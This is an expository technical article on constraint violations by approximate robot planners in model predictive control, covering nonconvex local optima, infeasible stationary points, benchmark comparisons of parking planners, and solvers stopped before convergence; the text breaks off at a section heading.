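# Constraint Violations by Approximate Planners: Nonconvex Solvers, Sampling Methods and Learned Models

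## Constrained planning and what counts as a violation

In robotics, a planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting where they lead. It uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to search over plans, which are sequences of future actions together with the states the model predicts will follow. It returns a plan that does well on some task, such as reaching a target quickly or using little energy. Constrained planning adds conditions that the plan must satisfy along the way, such as a motor's torque limit or a minimum distance from a wall. Engineers have used such planners to run four-legged robots, quadrotors, miniature race cars and an arm that cuts food. Outside the simplest cases, the search is approximate because the robot needs an answer within a fraction of a second and the exact problem is too hard to solve in that time. The planner may therefore return a plan that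 breaks a condition even though another plan would have satisfied it.

### The planning problem and the MPC loop

Time runs in steps of fixed length $h$. The state $x_i$ lists what the model tracks (for a car: position, heading, speed), and the action $u_i$ is what the planner controls, say acceleration and steering. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writes the problem over a horizon of $N$ steps in a form that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

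$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \Phi(x_N)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=\hat x,\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\quad g(x_i)\le 0,\quad x_N\in\mathcal X_f$$

The stage cost $\ell$ scores each step, and the terminal cost $\Phi$ scores the last state to approximate the cost beyond the horizon. The estimate $\hat x$ is the robot's current state as estimated from sensor data. The model $f$ maps a state and an action to the next state. The set $\mathcal U$ contains the actions the motors can deliver. The function $g$ is positive exactly when a state violates a state constraint. The terminal set $\mathcal X_f$, which some designs leave out, restricts where the plan may end. A plan that meets all of these conditions is feasible, and a problem is feasible if it has at least one such plan.

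A robot that computed one plan and then followed it to the end would ignore every gust of wind and every pedestrian who appeared after the start. Model predictive control (MPC) puts the search in a loop instead. At each step the controller

1. estimates the current state and updates the positions of targets and obstacles,
2. solves the problem above from that state,
3. applies only the first action, and
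4. measures again, shifts the horizon forward and starts over.

The other $N-1$ actions are only predictions, and the next solve replaces them. Because each new plan starts from where the robot actually is, the loop corrects many errors, though Lee warns that repeated optimization alone does not guarantee robustness. A longer horizon covers more of the first action's consequences but makes every solve take more computation. With a short horizon, an action that leads somewhere difficult can still score well.

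### Left or right of the disc

Put a vehicle at the origin with its target 10 m straight ahead, and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 m halfway, centred at $(5, 0)$. Treat the vehicle as a point with position $(p_x, p_y)$. It has to stay outside the disc:

$$g(x)=1-\sqrt{(p_x-5)^2+p_y^2}\;\le\; 0$$

One good plan passes the disc on the left, through $(5, 1.2)$, and another passes it on the right, through $(5, -1.2)$. Their average runs through $(5, 0)$, the centre of the disc.

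This makes the problem nonconvex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a minimization problem is convex if its feasible plans form a convex set and its cost is bowl-shaped. In a convex problem, a local optimum (a plan that no small change improves) is also the best plan overall, so a search that only moves to lower-cost plans ends at the best one. The textbook way to get a convex problem, as in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), is to use linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and convex constraint regions with flat sides. The free space around a disc is not convex, because a straight line between points on opposite sides of the disc passes through it.

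Nonlinear dynamics cause the same problem even without obstacles. If the vehicle drives at 2 m/s for one second, it ends at $(1, 1.73)$ when heading 60 degrees to the left and at $(1, -1.73)$ when heading 60 degrees to the right. The average heading is straight ahead and the average end point is $(1, 0)$, but a vehicle that drives straight ahead at this speed for one second reaches $(2, 0)$. The averaged motion therefore violates the model, even though both original motions obey it.

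The starting point of the search matters a great deal in practice. No series of small changes turns a left-hand plan into a right-hand one without dragging the path across the disc, so a solver that follows gradients typically stays on the side where it began, as Lee, Lee and Yoon explain in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026). The choices multiply with more obstacles, and four obstacles, each with a left and a right, give $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Fixing the sides does not make the problem convex. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) points out that the cost and the robot's dynamics can still leave several local optima within a single combination. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) simplifies the problem by replacing the free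 space at each moment of the plan with a convex region inside it. But no convex region that avoids the disc can contain both $(5, 1.2)$ and $(5, -1.2)$, so the procedure that draws the region also determines which side the path takes.

A planner can reach a bad local optimum without violating a constraint. In *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains* (2025), a standard tracking controller drove a wheeled robot greedily toward its target, and the robot stopped in front of the obstacle. It failed at its task but did not violate the collision constraint.

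### Hard constraints, guardrail costs and the model behind them

A hard constraint is a condition a plan must meet, whatever that costs the task. A guardrail cost is a term that is high when a plan breaks a safety condition, and the planner minimizes it along with the task cost:

$$J_{\text{task}} + w\sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,\;g(x_i)\bigr)$$

For the disc, $\max(0, g)$ is how many metres deep the planned position lies inside the obstacle, and the penalty weight $w$ sets how much each metre counts against the task. The best plan under this formula is the one with the lowest total, and its second term need not be zero.

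Control engineers call the same device a soft constraint. They usually add a slack variable $s \ge 0$, relax the condition to $g(x_i) \le s$ and penalize $s$ in the objective. Lee states plainly that a positive slack is a planned violation of the original requirement. He would keep physical actuator limits hard, and he notes that softening a collision constraint changes what counts as a "feasible" solution. Real controllers mix hard and soft constraints. Lee and colleagues keep the limits on speed and acceleration hard and put slack on obstacle avoidance, so that each of their sixteen left-right problems stays solvable even with a bad combination of sides.

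Guardrail costs are common wherever hard constraints are awkward to impose. Sampling planners, usually MPPI or CEM, search by drawing random plans. Classical MPPI relies on a penalty that does not guarantee safety, as *DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) and *BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) both note. Guardrail costs are also the safety mechanism in the agent design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has promoted in lectures such as *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) and *World Models* (2026).

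The function $f$ may come from physics or be learned from data. For a cart on a track with position $p$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$, the physical model is $p_{i+1}=p_i+hv_i+\tfrac12h^2a_i$ and $v_{i+1}=v_i+ha_i$, and it is easy to see from the equations what they leave out, such as friction. A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the assumptions behind the two: the conditions under which a physics simulator is valid can be stated explicitly, while a learned model's validity depends on its data and on how well it generalizes from them. The two kinds of model can also differ in how easily constraints can be checked. In the physical model, the vehicle's position is part of the state, so checking the disc takes one line of arithmetic. In a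 learned model, the state may instead be a list of numbers that the network computes from camera images, which can include everything needed for the task but omit information needed for a safety check.

### Four kinds of violation

"The planner violated the constraint" can mean four different things.

- *In-model violation.* The returned plan breaks the constraint in the planner's own model: the predicted path cuts 20 cm into the disc.
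- *Inter-sample violation.* The plan satisfies the constraint at the planned time points but not between them: one planned position lies just short of the disc and the next lies just beyond it.
- *Model-error violation.* The plan satisfies the constraint in the model but not in the world: the predicted path clears the disc by 10 cm, the road is wet, and the vehicle slides into it.
- *Dead end.* The constraint holds now, but no feasible plan remains at a later step: the vehicle is still clear of the disc, too fast to stop and too close to turn.

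In-model violations come from the search (or from a guardrail cost that the task objective outweighed), inter-sample violations from dividing time into steps, model-error violations from errors in $f$ and the state estimate, and dead ends from the finite horizon. These approximations are separate, so a method can fix one without fixing the others.

Lee works through a case where the search is reliable. A cart drives toward a target near a wall and plans its braking with the linear model above. The problem is convex, so a solver run to completion finds the best feasible plan or establishes that there is none. This rules out in-model violations, apart from rounding, but the other three kinds can still occur. Clearance still needs checking between the sampling instants. An error in the velocity estimate can make the controller underestimate its stopping distance. And since the problem has no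 terminal set, a feasible plan over the horizon doesn't guarantee feasibility beyond it.

Inter-sample violations are easy to produce. At 10 m/s with a step of 0.25 s, consecutive planned positions lie 2.5 m apart, and the disc is 2 m across. A plan can put one point 1.25 m before the centre and the next 1.25 m behind it, satisfy $g \le 0$ at both, and drive straight through the middle. Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, close this gap by adding one more quantity to the state, a running total $y$ of squared violation:

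$$\dot y(t)=\sum_j \max\bigl(0,\;g_j(x(t))\bigr)^2$$

They then require $y$ to end at its starting value. The right-hand side is never negative, so in the exact formulation $y$ can do this only if the path satisfies the constraints throughout, not just at the grid points. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) applies the same idea to several agents planning around one another.

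The underlying search is still local. Elango and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point of a penalized version of the problem, meaning a plan that no small change improves to first order. If that plan is feasible, it also satisfies the standard optimality conditions for the discretized problem. But the search may instead converge to a plan that breaks a constraint. The method therefore guards against inter-sample violations but can still produce in-model ones, which is the reverse of the cart's situation.

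Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that reaches a dead end because its short planning horizon makes it brake too late. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², plans one second ahead and replans every half second. It needs 40 m to stop. When a wall is 25 m away, holding full speed is feasible because the car covers only 20 m within the horizon. Half a second later the wall is 15 m away, and no feasible plan exists because even the hardest braking carries the car 17.5 m in the next second. The car satisfied every constraint until then, but a collision became unavoidable once the wall was less than 40 m away, before it came within the 20 m that the planner considered.

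Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Designers usually ensure it by requiring each plan to end in a terminal set, a region where some simple backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely (for a car facing a fixed wall, the controller can just keep the car stopped). At the next step, the planner can then form a feasible plan without any search by dropping the action just executed, keeping the rest, and appending one action from the backup controller.

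The argument assumes an exact model and fixed constraints, and neither assumption holds on streets. Benders and colleagues note that a moving obstacle can invalidate the shifted plan, so a proof of safety needs an added assumption about the surroundings, such as a known region that each obstacle will not leave. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that recursive feasibility presumes that the predictions and the incoming information are consistent with the true system and its sensors. A terminal set thus removes dead ends inside the model but does not protect against errors in the model. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of such an error, in which a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner selects that path without any fault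 in the search.

### The question

When a feasible plan exists, how often does an approximate planner fail to return one, and what happens then?

The opening condition matters because failing to find a plan that does not exist is not a planner error. In Lee's braking example, the cart moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. If only 0.15 m remains before the clearance limit, no search can find a feasible plan, and the mistake lies at some earlier step. The literature does not always distinguish problems that have no feasible plan from those where the solver fails to find one. Benders and colleagues, for instance, give a solver's numerical trouble as an example of the problem "becoming infeasible", although a feasible plan may still exist. Tolerances also affect what gets counted as a violation. Lee and colleagues accept a solution whose constraint errors stay below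 0.05, so a small in-model violation can be counted as a success.

A plan that enters the disc does not necessarily lead to a collision, because MPC executes only the first action of each plan. If the plan enters the disc at its fifteenth step, the controller has many more chances to find a better one. Those chances help less if every new search starts from the old plan and stays on the same side of the disc. The controller can also check the plan and reject it, but then it needs a fallback. Lee lists the remainder of an earlier verified plan, a local backup controller and a controlled stop, and adds that none of these is automatically safe from every state.

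## Local optima and solvers that find no safe plan where one exists

Most planners with hard constraints use a general-purpose solver for nonlinear programs, which are minimization problems whose objective and constraints can be any smooth functions. Let the vector $z$ contain all the actions and predicted states of a plan. The problem is to minimize an objective $J(z)$ subject to $c(z)=0$, which encodes the model, and $g(z)\le 0$, which encodes the obstacles and other limits. The solver starts from an initial guess and improves it step by step, using the values and slopes of these functions at the current plan. The final plan depends heavily on the initial guess and can pass through an obstacle.

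### What a solver certifies when it stops

*Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (Cederberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most common kinds of solver. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) approximates the problem near the current plan with one that has linear constraints and a quadratic cost, moves to that problem's solution, and repeats. An interior-point method replaces the inequality constraints with a barrier, a cost term that grows without limit near the edge of the allowed region, and weakens the barrier in stages.

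The search can pass through obstacles despite the barrier. Ipopt, a popular open-source interior-point solver, rewrites $g(z)\le 0$ as $g(z)+s=0$ with $s\ge 0$ and applies the barrier to $s$. This equation only has to hold when the solve ends, so before then the plan can run through the middle of the disc while $s$ is well above zero.

Both kinds of solver look for a plan that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Li, Stellato and Beeson (2026), in *GLENS*, write them with a numerical tolerance on every line; without it, they are

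$$\nabla J(z)+\nabla c(z)^{\top}\nu+\nabla g(z)^{\top}\lambda=0,\qquad c(z)=0,\qquad g(z)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda^{\top}g(z)=0$$

The multipliers $\nu$ and $\lambda$ work like contact forces. In the first equation, the constraint forces balance the pull of the task cost. The last equation makes the force zero for any inequality constraint that the plan does not touch. A path that hugs either side of the disc satisfies all the conditions, since the cost pulls it inward and the disc pushes it outward. The conditions involve only one plan and its immediate surroundings, so checking them for a path on the left gives no information about paths on the right.

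A point can satisfy the KKT conditions without being a local minimum. Cederberg and colleagues show Ipopt minimizing $x^3$ from $x=1$ and stopping at $x=0$, where the slope is zero but the function keeps decreasing as $x$ becomes negative. They also show Ipopt stepping over the nearest local minimum to a farther one. They write that when a solver reports success, it has typically found a KKT point. They report that solvers often find a KKT point in practice, and they recommend trying Ipopt first.

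Stopping at a KKT point is the harmless outcome for safety, because the point meets every constraint to within the tolerance, at least in the planner's model and at the planned time points. If the point is a poor local optimum, the robot takes a longer route or burns more fuel.

### Stuck at the centre of the disc

The harmful ending shows up in a problem with a single unknown. Place one waypoint directly above or below the centre of a disc of radius 1, at height $y$. It clears the disc if

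$$1-y^2\le 0$$

Let the task cost be $y^2$, so that small detours are cheaper. The best answers are $y=1$ and $y=-1$.

From a current height $y_k$, an SQP solver replaces the constraint with its tangent:

$$1-y_k^2-2y_k\,(y-y_k)\le 0$$

If the solver starts at $y_0=0.1$, the tangent condition is $0.99-0.2\,(y-0.1)\le 0$, which requires $y\ge 5.05$. The solver takes the allowed value with the lowest objective, which is 5.05. The jump is long because the violation changes slowly with height near the centre, and the tangent extends that gentle slope until the violation reaches zero. The next iterates are 2.62, 1.50, 1.08 and 1.003, and they converge to 1. The update is $y_{k+1}=\tfrac12(y_k+1/y_k)$, which is the old pencil-and-paper method for square roots applied to the number 1. If the solver starts at $-0.1$, it converges to $-1$ in the same way.

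If the solver starts at $y_0=0$ instead, the violation is 1 and its slope, $-2y$, is 0. The tangent condition becomes $1\le 0$, which no height satisfies, even though $y=1$ and $y=-1$ are feasible. Moving to 0.1 would lower the violation to 0.99, but that gain is second-order and does not appear in the slope. So $y=0$ is an infeasible stationary point, meaning that it breaks the constraint and no small change reduces the violation to first order.

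A solver can easily start at such a point, because the most natural initial guess for a vehicle with its target straight ahead is a straight line, which here runs through the centre of the disc. Steering slightly left of this line changes every cost and every clearance by the same amount as steering slightly right, so the slope with respect to steering is zero at every step of the plan. First-order information therefore gives the solver no direction in which to turn, although rounding errors will often dislodge it.

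Other traps do not depend on symmetry. Cederberg and colleagues use a single function, $f(x)=x^4-2x^2+0.5x+1$, as both cost and constraint, so the solver must minimize $f(x)$ subject to $f(x)\le 0$. Every $x$ between about $-1.35$ and $-0.65$ is feasible. The function also has a local minimum near $x=0.93$, but its value there is 0.48, which violates the constraint. Ipopt converged to an infeasible point in eight iterations. A small perturbation does not free a search from this local minimum, because the path to the feasible region crosses a peak where the violation reaches about 1.03.

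Let $\theta(z)=\tfrac12\|c(z)\|^2+\tfrac12\|\max(0,g(z))\|^2$ measure the total violation of a full plan $z$. The plan is an infeasible stationary point if $\theta(z)>0$ and $\nabla\theta(z)=0$. Many solvers compute part of each step to reduce the violation. A lemma in *Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Stochastic Optimization* (2023) shows that, for one such method, this part is zero exactly when the point is feasible or is an infeasible stationary point. At an infeasible stationary point, the solver therefore has no direction in which to repair the plan.

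Designers build solvers to stop at such points deliberately, because a point of locally least violation is a sensible place to give up if a problem has no feasible plan. *Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (2020) surveys algorithms that seek one out. *A primal-dual interior-point method capable of rapidly detecting infeasibility for nonlinear programs* (2018) proves that its solver converges fast near both KKT points and infeasible stationary points. In a convex problem, stopping at an infeasible stationary point would show that no feasible plan exists, because a violation that cannot be reduced locally cannot be reduced anywhere. In a nonconvex problem, the solver can stop at such a point even if a feasible plan exists elsewhere, so "infeasible" from a local solver means only that the search from that starting point found no further way to reduce the violation.

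Sometimes a second solver shows that a feasible plan exists when the first fails to find one. Akbari and Greeff (2026), in *CUDAMPC*, planned 100 steps ahead for ten agents that had to avoid one another. The open-source embedded control package acados stopped after 3.5 seconds without a feasible plan. Ipopt found one in about 4.5 seconds on average, according to the paper's results section, although the abstract says that both solvers failed. Both times are far too long for a controller that must act every 0.1 seconds.

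### The first guess picks the side

A gradient-based search typically stays on the side of the disc where it began. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that this restriction comes from the search method, not the planning problem. Lee and colleagues add that the restriction makes a standard MPC controller prone to deadlock when several obstacles constrain the same passage.

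A solver can keep returning the worse of two local minima for a long time as conditions change. An example in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) amounts to minimizing $x^4-x^2-\theta x$ for $x$ between $-0.75$ and $0.75$, where the surroundings determine $\theta$. At $\theta=0$ there are two equally good minima, one on each side of zero. As $\theta$ grows, the positive minimum becomes better, but the negative one survives until $\theta$ reaches about 0.54. At $\theta=0.5$, the objective value is 0.06 at the negative minimum and $-0.62$ at the positive one. Ipopt found the better minimum whenever it started at 0, but settled in the nearest one when it started at $-1$ or $1$. An MPC controller that starts each search from its previous plan can get stuck like the solver started at $-1$, staying in the worse minimum until it disappears and the plan has to jump to the other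 side.

*Pontryagin-Bellman Differential Dynamic Programming for Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization with Path Constraints* (2025) reports results from 500 random initial guesses for a single-revolution spacecraft orbit transfer. A classical shooting method, which guesses a few starting values and corrects them until the trajectory meets its target, converged from 181 of the guesses, or 36%. The paper's own method converged from 13 guesses when it treated the trajectory as one piece and from 72% of them when it split the trajectory into five. The chance that a poor guess succeeds therefore depends on how the engineer formulates the problem as well as on the problem itself. These figures measure only convergence, and a run that fails to converge does not necessarily violate a constraint.

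*Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators* (2026) compares planning methods for robot arms on mobile bases. One of the comparison methods refined its path by penalizing collisions. When it had to fall back on a naive initial guess, it often got stuck or converged to an infeasible trajectory that was prone to collision.

### The 820 parking problems

The most informative count comes from Shi (October 2026). *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* compared planners on 820 parking problems: 200 each of perpendicular, parallel and angled parking, 200 cluttered areas with random obstacles, and 20 cases from the published TPCAP benchmark. Every planner received the same car model and the same first guess, a coarse path from a graph search with a speed profile added. Shi wrote all the competing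 implementations. A separate program replayed each returned trajectory at 20 sub-steps per time interval and checked whether the car's full rectangle hit any of the original obstacles.

The competitors differ mainly in how they describe the obstacles. OBCA requires an exact minimum distance between car and obstacle at every time sample. OBCA-CT, Shi's extension of OBCA, adds protection between samples. STC-IPOPT confines each corner of the car to its own box at each sample, and Corridor-IPOPT uses Ipopt with Shi's safe regions. SCvx solves a sequence of convex approximations inside those regions, and SCvx-RB also updates the regions while solving.

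| Planner | Solved | Returned a trajectory that overlaps an obstacle | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi's planner | 818 | 0 | 2 |
| OBCA-CT, 3600 s limit | 809 | 0 | 11 |
| OBCA-CT, 60 s limit | 791 | 0 | 29 |
| STC-IPOPT | 786 | 16 | 18 |
| Corridor-IPOPT | 770 | 0 | 50 |
| OBCA, 0.10 m minimum distance | 741 | 76 | 3 |
| SCvx-RB | 718 | 0 | 102 |
| SCvx | 700 | 0 | 120 |
| OBCA, 0.02 m minimum distance | 472 | 345 | 3 |

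At least 819 of the 820 problems have a collision-free solution, since Shi's planner solved 818 and OBCA-CT, given an hour, solved one more. Nearly every failure in the last column is therefore a case where the planner missed an existing solution. SCvx missed 119 of the 819, about 15%, and Corridor-IPOPT missed 49, or 6%. In the failed runs of these two and of SCvx-RB, the solver stopped without finding a point that satisfied the constraints. SCvx worked inside regions that Shi's planner had fixed after its own search for a feasible trajectory, so wherever that search had succeeded, the regions contained a feasible trajectory for SCvx to find.

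OBCA fails in the opposite way. It almost always returned a trajectory, but with a minimum distance of 2 cm, 345 of its trajectories cut into an obstacle. These are inter-sample violations, which occur because the constraint applies only at the time samples. A parking car turns sharply, and its front corners, nearly four metres from the rear axle, swing along arcs between samples. The objective rewards a quick manoeuvre, which pushes the car up against the obstacles, where an arc is most likely to hit one. Raising the minimum distance to 10 cm cut the number of overlapping trajectories to 76. STC-IPOPT has a further gap because it constrains only the car's corners, not the sides between them.

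Shi closes the gap with geometry. One convex region must contain all four corners at both ends of an interval, so it also contains the straight line between the two positions of each corner. What remains is how far the arc bulges from that line. If the acceleration of a corner never exceeds $M$ during an interval of length $h$, the bulge is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{M h^2}{8}$$

With $M=1$ m/s² and $h=0.4$ s, the margin is 2 cm, and the planner shrinks the region by that much. To test the margin alone, Shi ran OBCA-CT with a minimum distance of 1 mm. Without the margin, 88 of 247 trajectories planned with a 0.4 s time step overlapped an obstacle, as did 151 of 249 planned with a 0.8 s step, by up to 6.5 cm. None of the 479 trajectories planned with the margin overlapped an obstacle, and the median manoeuvre took less than 0.1% longer. Elango and colleagues pursue the same goal by adding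 a running total of constraint violation to the state.

The protection holds only in the planner's model. Shi simulated cars that each differed from the model in one respect, such as a wheelbase 5% too long or a slow steering motor. With the standard 2 cm buffer, between 1 and 32 of 219 planned manoeuvres ended in a collision.

Much of Shi's lead over OBCA-CT comes from extra attempts. Shi's planner can try two more initial guesses when the first fails, which it did in 22 cases, solving 21 of them. With the first guess alone, it solved 797 cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from OBCA-CT's 791.

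Shi also tested bad guesses by shifting the coarse path sideways in 99 of the cases. At a shift of 1 m, 99% of the guesses hit an obstacle. Shi's planner still solved 96.5% and OBCA-CT about 90%, while the other methods that build safe regions around the path fell to between 0.5% and 14.1% because they had built those regions around a path that was already in collision.

### The rectangle that acados could not pass

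In *lapanda*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared their own solver, also called lapanda, with acados on a task where a small wheeled robot had to drive 2.4 m to a target on the far side of an obstacle. With a circular obstacle, both solvers succeeded, acados in 3.3 milliseconds and lapanda in 1.8. With a rectangular obstacle, acados failed in every configuration they tried, including two ways of approximating the second derivatives and a limit of 1,000 iterations.

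The rectangle needs an "or". A point is outside if it lies beyond the left edge, or the right, or the bottom, or the top. Chen and colleagues let $s_L, s_R, s_B, s_T$ measure how far the point lies on the inner side of each edge, with zero for a point beyond it, and required

$$\tfrac12\,s_L^2\,s_R^2\,s_B^2\,s_T^2=0$$

This is logically correct but very awkward for a solver that relies on slopes. At any allowed position, at least one factor is zero, and the slope of its square is also zero. The slope of the whole product is therefore zero. Linearizing the constraint at a safe plan gives $0=0$, which contains no information about where the obstacle is. The constraint also fails the linear independence constraint qualification, a standard condition that requires the slopes of the active constraints to be linearly independent. Without such a condition, even a local optimum may not satisfy the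 KKT conditions.

lapanda took 55 milliseconds and succeeded. It uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which charges for violations and raises the charge until they vanish, and its inner search does not rely on the KKT equations. Chen and colleagues describe this as a stress test outside the assumptions of their own theory.

They then replaced the product with a smooth approximation of the "or", but acados still failed when the robot stood still in the initial guess. It succeeded once they built a feasible trajectory by hand for the first solve and used each solution as the initial guess for the next. Chen and colleagues do not explain this second failure, but their vehicle equations may explain it. The robot can turn only while it rolls, and it can move sideways only if it already points sideways. When the model is linearized around a robot standing still and facing the target, the robot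 can only roll forward or back, so no small change to the plan takes it around an obstacle.

This example covers only one task, and the developers of a rival solver configured acados for it. But it does distinguish two causes of failure that a failure message alone would not. The constraint was poorly formulated, and the initial guess was still poor after they fixed the constraint.

### Wider searches and their cost

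The obvious remedy is to run the solver from several initial guesses and keep the best result. Each start requires a full solve, however, and many converge to the same minimum, as *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* notes. Good solutions can also be rare. In *Sampling-Based Global Optimal Control and Estimation via Semidefinite Programming* (2025), a local solver planning a double-pendulum swing-up always converged to one of three objective values, and it reached the best one only when a global search supplied the initial guess. Li and colleagues train a generative model on earlier solver runs to propose varied guesses close to local optima, which shifts computation to producing the training data. *Pareto-Optimal Entropy-Regularized Trajectory Optimization* (2026) keeps candidates that look uncompetitive early on, because they sometimes lead around an obstacle later, and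 reports solutions in environments where every baseline failed.

Another approach is to solve once for each combination of passing sides. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for a ship in traffic and executes the feasible result with the lowest objective value. Each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations, so avoiding ten ships would require 1,024 solves within one control period. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* limits the number by using a guidance planner to generate a few distinct routes. Local solvers then refine these routes in parallel, each under extra constraints that hold it to its route. The scheme can return only routes that the guidance planner generated.

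Convex corridors make each solve easier. *Off the Beaten Track* (2023) takes a collision-free path from a separate search and limits how far the robot may stray to the left and right of each point on it. Obstacles no longer create local minima inside those limits, but the result now depends on the first path, as the spoiled guesses in the parking test showed. Even a sound corridor can restrict the planner to a poor solution. In one cluttered case, Shi's car needed 29.6 seconds with fixed regions and 21.7 seconds when the planner redrew them along the way.

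Feasibility restoration temporarily ignores the task objective and minimizes only the constraint violation. Shi's planner begins this way, and when the car overlaps an obstacle, it constructs the safe region so that the violated constraint gives a direction out of the obstacle. The planner solved 96.5% of the cases with the worst initial guesses, while an earlier version without this feature solved 43.9%. But restoration is itself a local search, and Shi proves only that it tends toward a feasible trajectory or a "local infeasible critical point". In one cluttered case with long, thin obstacles, it stopped after 24 seconds, including restarts, with the constraints still violated. OBCA-CT found a manoeuvre for the same case after 530 seconds. Some solvers instead keep every intermediate plan feasible, but they need a feasible plan to start from, and *An Almost Feasible Sequential Linear Programming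 Algorithm* (2024) reports that this requirement caused difficulties on complex control problems.

None of these methods can prove that no safe plan exists, but a global search can in principle. For the rectangle, a mixed-integer solver would add a whole-number variable at each time step to record which edge the robot is beyond. Twenty steps and four edges give $4^{20}$ combinations, about a trillion, and the solver computes bounds to discard large groups of them at once. If the model is linear and the cost convex, each combination leaves a convex problem, so a search that runs to completion either returns the best plan or proves that none satisfies the constraints at the sampled times. A car that steers has a nonlinear model, so each combination leaves a nonconvex problem. Global methods exist for this general case, but Cederberg and colleagues describe them as often computationally prohibitive.

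## Solvers stopped before they converge

Many controllers do not have time to let a solver converge. Pillitteri and Bemporad (2026), in *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulated a robot arm that needed a new action every 50 milliseconds. The solver Ipopt took 212 milliseconds on average to solve one planning problem, and 5.8 seconds in the worst case. Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025), in *Safe-by-Design*, point out that nobody can guarantee a runtime for nonconvex problems like these. Engineers therefore cap the number of iterations, and the robot acts on whatever plan the solver has reached by then. That plan may break a constraint that the solver would have satisfied after a few more iterations.

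### One quadratic program per control period

The approximate problem that SQP solves at each iteration is called a quadratic program. At the current plan $z_k$, the solver uses it to find the best change $d$:

$$\min_d\; \nabla J(z_k)^{\top}d+\tfrac12 d^{\top}B\,d\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(z_k)+\nabla c(z_k)\,d=0,\quad g(z_k)+\nabla g(z_k)\,d\le 0$$

The next plan is $z_{k+1}=z_k+d$. The matrix $B$ approximates the curvature of the problem. If the task objective is a sum of squares, the Gauss–Newton method computes $B$ from first derivatives alone. The quadratic program's objective then never curves downward, so the program is convex and a solver can handle it quickly and reliably.

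The real-time iteration scheme, which Moritz Diehl, Hans Georg Bock and Johannes Schlöder published in 2005, takes one such step per control period. The controller shifts its previous plan forward in time, linearizes around it, solves one quadratic program and applies the first action. It therefore takes one step on each of a series of slightly different problems, without solving any of them to convergence. This works well as long as the solution moves little from one period to the next. *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky, 2019) lists applications to engines, kites, cranes, race cars and wind turbines. On the simulated arm, one step took 2.5 milliseconds on average.

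### Which side of the limit an unfinished plan falls on

The quadratic program enforces the linearized constraints, not the true ones. Take a vehicle that should go as fast as possible with a speed limit of 1 m/s. In two dimensions the limit is $v_x^2+v_y^2\le 1$. Along a single line this becomes $v^2\le 1$, and SQP replaces it with

$$v_k^2+2v_k\,(v-v_k)\le 1$$

Linearized at $v=2$, the constraint is $4+4\,(v-2)\le 1$, so the fastest allowed speed is 1.25. The next iterates are 1.025 and 1.0003. A controller that stops after one step exceeds the limit by 25%. One step from $v=0.5$, a legal speed, also ends at 1.25. The function $v^2$ curves upward, so its tangent lies below it and the linearized constraint is looser than the real one.

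Keep-out constraints curve the other way. In the earlier example with a waypoint above the centre of a disc, the constraint was $1-y^2\le 0$ and the task favoured small detours. Starting from $y=2$, SQP produces the same numbers, 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, but every value above 1 is now safe, so stopping early only makes the detour wider. In the plane, linearizing the distance to the disc replaces the disc with a straight line that touches its edge, and each planned position must stay on the side of the line away from the disc. This excludes some free space and can leave the quadratic program with no solution, but no position that satisfies the linearized constraint lies inside the disc.

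That protection covers only the positions in the plan, and in an unfinished plan those positions need not follow from the actions. Suppose a vehicle drives at 2 m/s for one second and must end at least 1 m to the left of its present line. At heading $\theta$ it ends $2\sin\theta$ metres to the left. Linearized around straight ahead, the model predicts $2\theta$, so the solver picks $\theta=0.5$ radians and records a sideways position of exactly 1 m. The vehicle actually moves only 0.96 m left. It also moves forward 1.76 m rather than the predicted 2 m, an error that would help if the constraint were a wall ahead. Whether the error from linearized dynamics helps or hurts therefore depends on where the obstacle is.

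Linear constraints, such as fixed upper and lower bounds on each action, hold after every full SQP step. A plan from a solver stopped early can therefore satisfy the motor limits exactly and still collide with an obstacle.

### Stability needs a feasible plan, not the best one

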